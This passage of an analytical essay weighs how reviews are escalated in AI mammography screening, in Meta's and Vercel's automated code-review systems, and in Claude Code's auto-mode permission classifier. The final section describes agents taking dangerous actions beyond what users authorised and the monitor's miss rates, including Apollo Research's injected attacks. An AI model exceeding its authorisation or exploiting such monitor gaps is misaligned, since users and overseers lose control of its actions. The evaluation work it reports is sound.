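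Other missed cancers grow too slowly to surface within two years. The interval cancers and those found at screening add up to 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that existed in both groups but that doctors have so far found only in the AI group. Some of these might never have done harm. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, though none of those 23 was of the lowest grade.

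This affects the reviewer catch rate, which is called sensitivity in screening. Gommers and colleagues put it at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Both figures leave out cancers that nobody has found yet. The double-reading group probably has more of these, so its true catch rate is likely to be lower than 73.8%.

A better score won't necessarily reduce the number of missed cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one, on past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share stayed at about 45%.

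### From readings to hours

MASAI did not measure how long the readings took. Lång and colleagues assumed 50 readings an hour and estimated from this that the first 80,000 women had required 4.6 fewer months of one radiologist's work. The same assumption gives a saving of 969 hours for the whole trial.

The saving in hours is 44% only if the average reading takes equally long in both groups. If readings in the AI group took 25% longer, the saving would fall to 30%. It would be 16% if they took 50% longer, and zero if they took 79% longer.

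One reason to expect a longer average is that the software removed second readings only from examinations with lower scores, which are probably quicker to read. In the German study, radiologists using AI spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The study couldn't time the comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the tag itself made radiologists faster. If an examination with a score of 10 in MASAI took three times as long as any other, the time spent on first and second readings would fall by 40%, compared with 46% if all examinations took equally long. The difference is modest because few examinations had the top score.

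Looking at the software's marks might also take time. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists each read 150 examinations with and without AI support. They averaged 30.8 seconds per examination with it and 29.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. If AI support really did make reading take 5% longer, and did the same in MASAI, the saving would still be about 41%. But half the examinations in that experiment showed cancer, and radiologists may read more slowly when they know that nobody else will look at a real patient's images.

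Consensus meetings and recalls take far longer than ordinary readings, and the AI group had slightly more of both. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI...*, give average times from the Norwegian screening programme of 41 seconds for a reading and 2 minutes 12 seconds for a consensus case. They also allow an hour of one radiologist's time for each woman recalled. Applying those times to MASAI's counts, with two radiologists at each consensus meeting, gives a rough estimate of the hours:

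| Radiologist hours | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| First and second readings | 652 | 1,204 |
| Consensus meetings | 148 | 144 |
| Assessing recalled women | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Total | 1,910 | 2,375 |

The saving is 465 hours, or 20% of the total, even though first and second readings fell by 46%. Part of the extra time for recalls is worthwhile, since the AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, and most of those women would have needed the same tests eventually. If each recall took half an hour instead of the assumed hour, the saving would be about 27%.

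Even a large saving on reading may free only a small part of a radiologist's week. Hovda and colleagues estimate that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so replacing one of the two readers entirely with software would free 4.5%. If the recall rate also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would take more time than the software saved.

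### Score, routing and reading aid together

Radiologists in MASAI's AI group saw a score, had suspicious areas marked for them, followed special instructions for the riskiest cases and usually worked without a second reader. The trial compared this combination with ordinary double reading, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

The quality of the score had little effect on the number of readings saved. The software sent 3,800 women, 7.2% of its group, to two readers because of their scores. Choosing 3,800 women at random would have saved just as many readings. A good score should help the second readings find more cancers, but testing that would have required a third group in which the same number of second readings went to women chosen at random.

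Better routing can't explain the extra cancers either. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 23 more in a group the size of MASAI's. If second readings add no more than that in Sweden, even perfect routing could only have kept those 23 and matched the double-reading group's 262 cancers, but the AI group had 338. Presumably most of the difference comes from the marks and from radiologists looking harder at examinations with high scores, and some of it from chance.

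The trial provides even less evidence about calibration. Transpara's developers set its scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, which makes the score a ranking rather than a probability. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in 7.2% of examinations with a score of 10 and 0.7% of those with a score of 9. Replacing the scores with those percentages would not have changed which women got two readers.

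The cut-off was a fixed score on a scale that did not exactly fit the local population, so 7.2% of women received a second reading for being high risk, rather than the intended 10%. If 10% had received one, radiologists would have done about 1,500 more readings and the saving would have been 42.8%.

MASAI also differs from most escalation policies because a person read every examination, so its coverage was zero. Among the first 80,000 women, leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have saved at least another 30,464 readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. Six may be an underestimate, because radiologists who saw a low score may have overlooked cancers they would otherwise have noticed.

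AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which humans did not read the two-thirds of examinations that software rated low risk. According to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026), workload fell by 63.6% and the cancer detection rate rose by 15%. The recall rate also rose by 15%, which failed the study's test for an acceptable increase. If each recall takes an hour, much of the time saved on reading could be spent assessing the women recalled.

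MASAI's percentages would be hard to apply to AI agents. All its readings took place at one Swedish unit, mostly by experienced radiologists, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Mammograms are also unusually uniform to review. Radiologists answer the same question about every examination, and over 99% of the Norwegian readings took less than ten minutes. An agent's output might be a one-line code change or a week of experiments, so halving the number of reviews could save almost no time if the long ones remain. In screening, 93% of women could do without a second reader because cancer is rare. Agents fail far more often on long research tasks, so no score, however good, could safely exempt 93% of that work from a thorough check.

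## Letting low-risk code changes skip human review at Meta and Vercel

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Meta and the web-hosting company Vercel go further and let software approve some code changes that no person has read. Both have published figures on how quickly those changes were merged and how often engineers had to undo them.

Meta's reviewers were falling behind. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. Changes also became about twice as long. Reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

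Meta addresses this with RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a code change, and a change "lands" when it joins the shared codebase.) RADAR runs a series of checks on each change. If the change passes them all, it can land without a person approving it first. Otherwise, it goes to a human reviewer.

### The checks a change must pass

RADAR first looks at who or what wrote the change, because the later checks are stricter for some sources than for others. The usual settings are:

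| Source of the change | What Meta requires of the source | Risk limit | Does a language model read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that makes a fixed edit | Approval of the script | None | No |
| Script that uses AI | Approval of its set-up | Safest 20% | Yes |
| AI agent following a runbook | Clean record over 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes |
| Human author | Suitable role and an on-call team | Safest 5% | Yes |

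Some scripts make a fixed edit, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. Once a person has checked such a script, RADAR accepts its edits without checking each one.

A runbook is a set of prewritten instructions that an AI agent follows for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. To skip human review, a runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in a live service) over the previous 60 days, and people must have reverted or rejected few of them. The runbook must also have landed enough changes in that time for its record to be meaningful. Meta caps how many changes each runbook can land per day, with limits from 10 to 2,000, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. Two runbooks that make identical edits can be treated differently because one has a worse record. This resembles correcting an agent's confidence separately for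 each kind of task, which can improve the ranking as well as the calibration.

Next, the static checks look at a change's status and location without considering what the code does. RADAR sends a change to a person if it touches open-source code or code subject to financial-reporting rules, or if it needs additional approvals. If the author is human, RADAR also excludes drafts, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, and changes containing certain phrases or files.

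The third check is the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause a production incident. RADAR uses the score as a percentile, so a limit of P20 lets through only the 20% of changes rated least risky. Each part of the company can set its own limits, and one has relaxed the limit for automated changes so far that the score effectively excludes none of them.

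A language model then reads the code and sorts every part of the change into safe categories, such as formatting or added tests, or risky ones, such as logic errors and security holes. It accepts the change only if everything is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes rated 8, 9 or 10 went wrong, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the confidence scores are calibrated. The 8 is probably better understood as a cut-off on the model's own scale than as an 80% chance that the change is safe.

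Finally, the change must pass automated checks with fixed rules, such as tests. Automated changes then wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them. A human author whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, in which case RADAR postpones the review without saving any reviewer time. If the change meets stricter criteria, the author can skip the later review too.

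RADAR does not cover open-source code. However, PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now uses a system modelled on RADAR that lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

### Six times the yield of random review

Meta uses the Diff Risk Score for much more than RADAR. Some teams used to freeze their code during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping week, but the score now lets them keep landing low-risk changes. Meta says that during one partner event in 2024, developers landed over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal impact on its services.

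Adams and colleagues illustrate the score's purpose with an example in which the flagged 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A random 10% would include 10% of them on average, so the flagged changes contain six times as many. Reviewers would also catch six times as many errors per hour if they spent as long on each flagged change as on any other and noticed the same share of errors.

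Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, give fuller results for early versions of the score. They tested several models on 181,052 past changes from one part of Meta, of which 305 had caused severe incidents. The best model did as follows:

| Changes flagged | Share of incidents among them | Yield compared with random review |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 26.2% | 5.2 times |
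| Riskiest 10% | 42.3% | 4.2 times |
| Riskiest 50% | 88.5% | 1.8 times |

Most of the score's advantage over random selection comes from the riskiest tenth of changes. The 40% of changes between that tenth and the midpoint contained 46% of the incidents, only slightly more than a random 40% would. Even in the riskiest tenth, only about one change in 140 caused an incident. If that tenth contained 60% of incidents and the overall incident rate stayed the same, a reviewer would still read about 99 harmless changes for each harmful one.

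"Catching" is too strong a word here. Meta's engineers normally review each other's code before it lands, so a reviewer had presumably already approved most of the changes that caused the 305 incidents. Another ordinary review would not necessarily have prevented the incidents.

Using the score to decide which changes can skip review raises a related problem, because the model learned which changes cause incidents despite review. If reviewers reliably fix a certain kind of mistake, changes that contain it will rarely cause incidents, and the model will rate them as safe even though they may not be safe without review.

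Only about one code change in 430 caused an incident, so Abreu and colleagues adjusted the training data until one in six had. A model trained this way will tend to overstate risk many times over, but this doesn't affect RADAR's percentile limits, which depend only on how the changes rank against each other. When Adams and colleagues describe part of their work as "calibration", they mean choosing the percentile.

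### Reverts and incidents at Meta

RADAR has examined 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or about 62%. At its peak, it examined 25,000 changes in a day. The 62% is a share of the changes RADAR examined, not of all changes at Meta. The two totals come from the system's own records and have no comparison group.

Meta relaxed a risk limit from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. In a seven-day period after that, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the new limit raised approvals without making the system less safe. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and their safety figures combine changes from before and after the new limit. They also acknowledge that Meta may have altered the language model or the validation rules at around the same time. The reported figures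 therefore don't show how much the new limit affected approvals or safety.

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth of that for other changes. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but low-risk changes, such as deleting unused code or fixing a comment, should fail less often whoever reviews them.

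In the 2023 data behind Abreu and colleagues' tests, the safer half of changes caused 11.5% of the incidents and the riskier half caused 88.5%. Both halves had ordinary review, yet the safer half's incident rate was about an eighth of the riskier half's. RADAR also selects changes by their source's record and by what the code does, so its gap should be wider. A ratio of one-fiftieth shows that RADAR chooses safe changes, but not whether human reviewers would have prevented the few incidents.

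Removing safe changes from the human queue also makes the remaining changes look worse. In the 2023 data, 0.17% of all changes caused an incident. If the safer half had gone to RADAR, the rate among the rest would have been 0.30%, even though nobody had got worse at writing or reviewing code.

Meta calculated the revert and incident rates per change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that RADAR did not land. If none of those changes led to a revert or an incident, for instance because their authors abandoned them, the rates per landed change would be 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be about half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one-thirtieth.

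Meta rightly asked whether human reviewers would have caught the incidents. Experts examined all of them by hand and, in the paper's wording, "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would not have caught them. But the experts were judging with hindsight. A firmer answer would need a group of equally safe changes that people did review, which Adams and colleagues don't have.

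Counting reverts and incidents also misses some errors. Developers may fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and a security hole or confusing code may cause no trouble for months. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out such harm and that some reverts are only precautions. They recommend studying escaped defects over a longer period.

Across Meta as a whole, however, internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains the company had hoped for, according to a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026). According to Veja's summary of the investigation, *Zuckerberg planejou substituir equipes da Meta por IA, mas projeto fracassou*, AI-assisted code changes on internal platforms rose by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users rose by only 36%. Technical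 and security incidents increased by 40%, and the time teams spent resolving them increased by 70%.

Meta told Reuters that it had never assumed it would carry out every restructuring scenario it considered, but it did not comment on these figures. The figures don't link the extra incidents to RADAR, and incidents could have increased simply because Meta produced much more code. RADAR's published results don't include the hours engineers spent fixing what went wrong.

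### What "over 330%" can mean

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close by "over 330%" compared with human review. Time to close runs from when an author publishes a change until it lands or the author abandons it. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure can't be a percentage reduction. DX's *what are code reviews even for*, an essay in a newsletter about developer productivity, interprets it as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 77%.

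The median review wall time, the time a change spends waiting for review and being reviewed, fell by 35%. This suggests that skipping the queue explains only a small part of the faster closing. If the median time to close fell from ten hours to three, for example, the median review time for RADAR changes could be at most three hours, since review happens within that time. A 35% fall to three hours would mean a drop from 4.6 hours, so review would account for at most about 1.6 of the seven hours saved. Medians can't be subtracted exactly, but much of the reduction in closing time probably has another cause. RADAR's changes may be simpler and need fewer revisions before they land.

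The study's design can't rule this out. Adams and colleagues describe it as similar to difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an outcome changed over time in two groups. Done properly, this method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one always having simpler code changes. But the results they present simply compare RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones, and they don't publish the statistical model.

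Both figures also include waiting, which doesn't use any of a reviewer's time. RADAR's results don't include an estimate of the active review time saved, although Meta measures it in other studies.

### An extra reviewer for the riskiest 5%

One of those studies was a randomised test in which Meta added review for changes with the highest risk scores. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, covers 15,794 changes that the Diff Risk Score had placed in the riskiest 5%. Over five weeks, 7,981 of them went through the usual process. For the other 7,813, software assigned an additional reviewer and warned the author if they tried to land the change without resolving the risk. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

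| Outcome | Change with the extra reviewer |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk limit | +9.6% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| Active time that reviewers spent on the change | +1.0% |
| Time from publication to landing | +0.5% |

Because assignment was random, the new procedure almost certainly caused these differences. Reviewer time rose surprisingly little, given that every change had an extra reviewer. Perhaps many of the extra reviewers hardly looked at the code, or replaced someone who would otherwise have reviewed it.

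It is less clear whether the changes became safer. A lower final score is only the model's estimate of risk, and Paraspatki and colleagues did not report incidents. Five weeks would probably have been too short to detect a difference in them. If the riskiest 5% still caused incidents at the 2023 rate of about 0.9%, each group would have had around 70 incidents, and the test could reliably have detected only a reduction of about 40% or more. Like MASAI, the test had no group in which the extra review went to cases chosen at random, so it can't show how much the score helped.

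A second test kept the extra reviewer but changed how the software chose that person. It covered 5,372 code changes from the riskiest 2.5% over two weeks. The new method favoured people who had recently worked with the author or on the same files, and the reviewers it chose commented 9.9% more. Active review time rose by 10.8%, with no detectable difference in how many authors abandoned their changes or in the final risk scores.

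### Two labels at Vercel

Vercel's system is simpler than RADAR, and the company compared unreviewed low-risk changes with reviewed ones. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) is the company's own account of the system, which is built partly on its own products. The codebase it describes contains Vercel's website, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests (PRs, or requests to merge a code change) a week.

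Until recently, Vercel required a person to approve every change before it could merge. Changes took 29 hours on average to merge once they were ready for review. More than half of the approvals came without comments, and reviewers approved 18% of changes in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that most reviews protected against very little.

A language model now reads the title, description and code of each change, and labels it high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes include those that affect payments, security, infrastructure or how users log in. Styling, tests, documentation and features still switched off usually count as low-risk. The model must quote lines of the code before choosing a label, and chooses "low-risk" if it finds no evidence of danger. Regardless of the model's label, any change to 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and a person must review changes to certain protected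 files.

Vercel tuned the model to err toward unnecessary reviews rather than missed risks. The model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes. The other 8% of security changes are labeled low-risk, although some of these may touch protected files. The model gives no confidence figure, so its calibration can't be measured and the team can't use the labels to rank changes within each group. To review slightly more or fewer changes, the team would have to change the model's instructions or add another rule.

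Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the label appeared only as a note while the team spent about three weeks improving the instructions. In the second, the system posted its reasoning on every change, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, it approved low-risk changes by itself, though authors could still ask for a review. Vercel decided in advance to stop if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%, if it had to roll back too many releases, or if engineers turned against the system.

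### No reverts in 671 unreviewed changes

Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none. They reverted two of the 513 reviewed low-risk changes (0.39%). Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

With only two reverts among 1,184 changes, any effect of review on the revert rate would have been hard to measure. If review had no effect and all the changes were equally risky, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the revert rate run from zero to 0.6% for the unreviewed changes and from 0.1% to 1.4% for the reviewed ones. These results are consistent with review having no effect, but also with skipping review raising the revert rate several times over.

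The unreviewed changes may also have been safer from the start. Vercel did not randomly assign the 513 reviewed changes that it calls a control group. Engineers chose whether to ask for a review, and they probably asked more often when they were unsure of their code.

The results support the low-risk labels. Engineers reverted only 0.39% of reviewed low-risk changes, well below the usual 1.7% for all changes. As at Meta, the low failure rate seems to come mostly from choosing safe changes.

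Reverts are a weak test at Vercel for the same reason as at Meta, and Vercel doesn't say how long it waited for faults to appear. At more than 400 changes a week, the 671 unreviewed changes cover only about three or four weeks. A slightly slow page, or code that will be hard to extend next year, would be unlikely to show up in that time.

Vercel also reports that reviewers formally asked for corrections on 0.9% of low-risk changes, which gives a better idea of how many problems skipping review might have missed. If that is a share of the reviewed changes, the same rate would mean that about six of the 671 unreviewed changes contained something a reviewer would have wanted corrected. If it is a share of all 1,184 low-risk changes, the rate among reviewed changes was higher, and the number is about 14. Engineers chose which changes to send for review, so the true number could be lower, and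 not every correction concerns an error. If each skipped review would have taken five minutes, reviewers saved about 56 hours. Even with 14 uncorrected problems, skipping review would save time overall unless each problem took more than four hours on average to deal with later.

Phamous and colleagues argue that mandatory review "was already theater", because about half of the approvals had no written comments. That is good evidence that many reviews were superficial, but it doesn't show that the requirement was useless. The benefit of a review system comes from the minority of reviews that find something, and developers may be more careful when they expect someone to read their code.

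Human approval did not guarantee that a change was safe. The only rollback during the experiment that involved an incident was of a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the model had labelled high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved.

### From 13 reviews a week to five

The average time to merge fell by 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9, mostly because code changes spent less time waiting. This compares all changes before and after the switch, so anything else that differed between the two periods could have contributed. During the experiment, the median time to merge was half an hour for changes that skipped review and 2.3 hours for those that didn't.

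The number of reviews per reviewer fell from 13 a week to just over five. This is closer to a measure of reviewer time, but the missing reviews were probably the quick ones. If the eight missing reviews had taken five minutes each and the remaining five take 30 minutes each, weekly review time would fall from 190 minutes to 150. That is a saving of 21%, compared with a 62% fall in the number of reviews. The whole saving would disappear if reviewers spent eight minutes longer on each remaining change. That might be a good use of the time, because scrutiny tends to fall as reviews pile up.

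The reported fall is also hard to reconcile with Vercel's other figures. Engineers still sent 43% of low-risk changes for voluntary review, and the number of changes per active author rose by 46%. If the numbers of authors, reviewers, and reviewers per change stayed the same, reviews should have fallen by no more than about 37%. Vercel may have left voluntary reviews out of the count, or had fewer people review each change. The 58% in the title is hard to explain too, because engineers chose to skip review for only 57% of low-risk changes, and high-risk changes can't skip it. The title's figure may come from a later period.

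Some evidence suggests that reviewers paid more attention to the changes that needed it. The wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to nine. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, with the second figure based on 261 changes. Phamous and colleagues attribute more thorough reviewing to the lighter workload.

The labels themselves may explain at least part of the rise. The 261 changes come from what Vercel calls "stage 2". If this is the second phase, the system was not yet approving changes and the workload had not fallen, but every reviewer could see a warning and the reasons for it. Some of the concerns may also not have been real flaws, and Vercel doesn't report how many led to a correction. Not all reviewers became more careful, since they still approved 11.9% of high-risk changes with little or no scrutiny,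 compared with 12.4% before.

Time spent on review can have benefits besides catching errors. At Vercel, 70% of voluntary reviews produced no comments, but some teams still do them to share knowledge and work together. DX cites a study at Microsoft in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects, and more than half of developers said they used reviews to explore other solutions. DX warns that engineers may gradually lose their shared understanding of a system if software approves more of its changes. Adams and colleagues recognise this trade-off but think it is favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review.

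## Replacing permission prompts with a classifier in Claude Code

Meta and Vercel decide who should read a code change once it is finished. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs decisions earlier and far more often because it must get permission for individual actions while it works, such as running a command or deleting a file. By default, it used to ask a person each time. Now a second AI model, the classifier, makes most of those decisions. Anthropic has compared the classifier with people, and one of its tests measured how often reviewers catch a dangerous command after answering many prompts.

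### Approving every command by hand

Claude Code used to require approval by default before every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users who found this tiresome could write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, or turn prompts off altogether.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear.

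A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve just as many commands if 97% of them were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. But people often reject a plan because they want something different, so the two rates aren't comparable measures of attention.

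Before the classifier, some users read the permission prompts, some clicked through them without reading, and some never saw any, so full review is an unrealistic baseline here too.

### A quick filter and a second look

Anthropic launched the new system, called auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default on most of its paid plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

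The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. Actions that pass this stage proceed. If the first stage flags an action, the model processes the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely necessary.

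The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to approve something dangerous, and found that it performed worse with them. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

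When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, usually without involving a person. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. Users can also write rules that always trigger a prompt, or approve blocked actions from a list. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run that reached either limit, but now it refuses the action and continues.

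The handover therefore depends on how many actions the classifier has blocked, not on its confidence in any single decision. Anthropic publishes no confidence figures for the classifier, so outsiders can't check its calibration. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built something closer to calibrated escalation. His prototype used a small model to approve the 90% of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He abandoned it when auto mode came out, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

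### What the second stage trades away

Anthropic published these results in March:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

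The second stage can only clear actions that the first stage has flagged. On the real cases, it cleared about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct flags. Whether avoiding those false alarms justifies missing more dangerous actions depends on how often agents attempt them, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms and let through one more dangerous action. If a person needed ten seconds to clear each false alarm, the second stage would save time only if the extra dangerous action took less than about two hours to fix. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, that limit would be about 22 hours.

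Most false alarms make the agent retry and take none of the user's time. They affect the user mainly by counting toward the limit of 20 blocks. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session of harmless actions would reach that limit after about 235 actions on average, and at 0.4% after about 5,000. False alarms probably come in clusters, because the classifier may not recognize a company's server as safe and will then block every attempt to use it. Three blocks in a row are therefore more likely than these rates imply.

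The 17% is a rough estimate. With 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch. These cases are promising for escalation because a user can often say in seconds whether they intended an action, whereas finding a bug in someone else's code can take an hour.

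Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for people who were carefully checking every action. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute this result to a different workload and don't think it contradicts the 17% figure.

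### One dangerous command among the prompts

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier directly with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

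The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published overlap gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If people had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. That is 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so the average human catch rate would overstate how much a second check by a person would add.

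The testers also approved 800 (85%) of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. That rate may not apply to the actions that auto mode hands back to users, because the dangerous prompt in the study looked like any other, whereas a user who gets control back after three blocks knows that something is wrong. Auto mode relies on human judgement at that point, but Anthropic doesn't report how often users make the right decision.

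The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to ordinary users. The testers were working outside their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. They may have assumed that a test environment was safe, or hurried because they were being paid for a session. A developer with access to live customer data would probably check more carefully. The test also favored the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the classifier's known weakness is judging whether the user has consented.

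Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it doesn't report a false-alarm rate for this study, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March was measured on different actions with an earlier version. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He would also like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

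Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On the attacks Apollo had kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The overall miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

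Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, and the figures don't show how often the systems flagged each kind of session. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had the same rate of harmful sessions overall.

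### Catch rates fall as prompts accumulate

The most important finding for escalation is that testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The batch of 1,000 outputs used earlier had a fixed reviewer catch rate of 80%, however many outputs people read. If catch rates fall as the number of reviews grows, a policy that escalates less can improve the reviews that remain. Imagine 1,000 sessions with 100 prompts each, and one dangerous command at a random point in every session. If people catch 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the rest, they catch 110 of the 1,000.

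Suppose a filter removes half the prompts in each session, all of them harmless. People never get past the fiftieth prompt, so they catch 170 of the 1,000 dangerous commands. Even if the filter let about 350 of the dangerous commands run without a prompt, people would still catch 110 of the other 650. The same number of dangerous commands would escape as without the filter, but people would review half as many prompts.

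Reviewing can be worthwhile even when the catch rate is low. Suppose a prompt takes five seconds and a dangerous command that gets through wastes ten hours. Under the threshold rule, asking is worthwhile with a 17% catch rate if more than about one command in 1,200 is dangerous. With a 5% catch rate, more than one in 360 must be dangerous.

Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Even if the timing was random, testers who click quickly would tend to have seen more prompts by then, and they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers had passed 50 prompts. If 100 had, the 5% would represent about five people.

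*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of real projects, points to the same conclusion but can't measure the catch rate. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the early and late periods of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining reviews only left comments.

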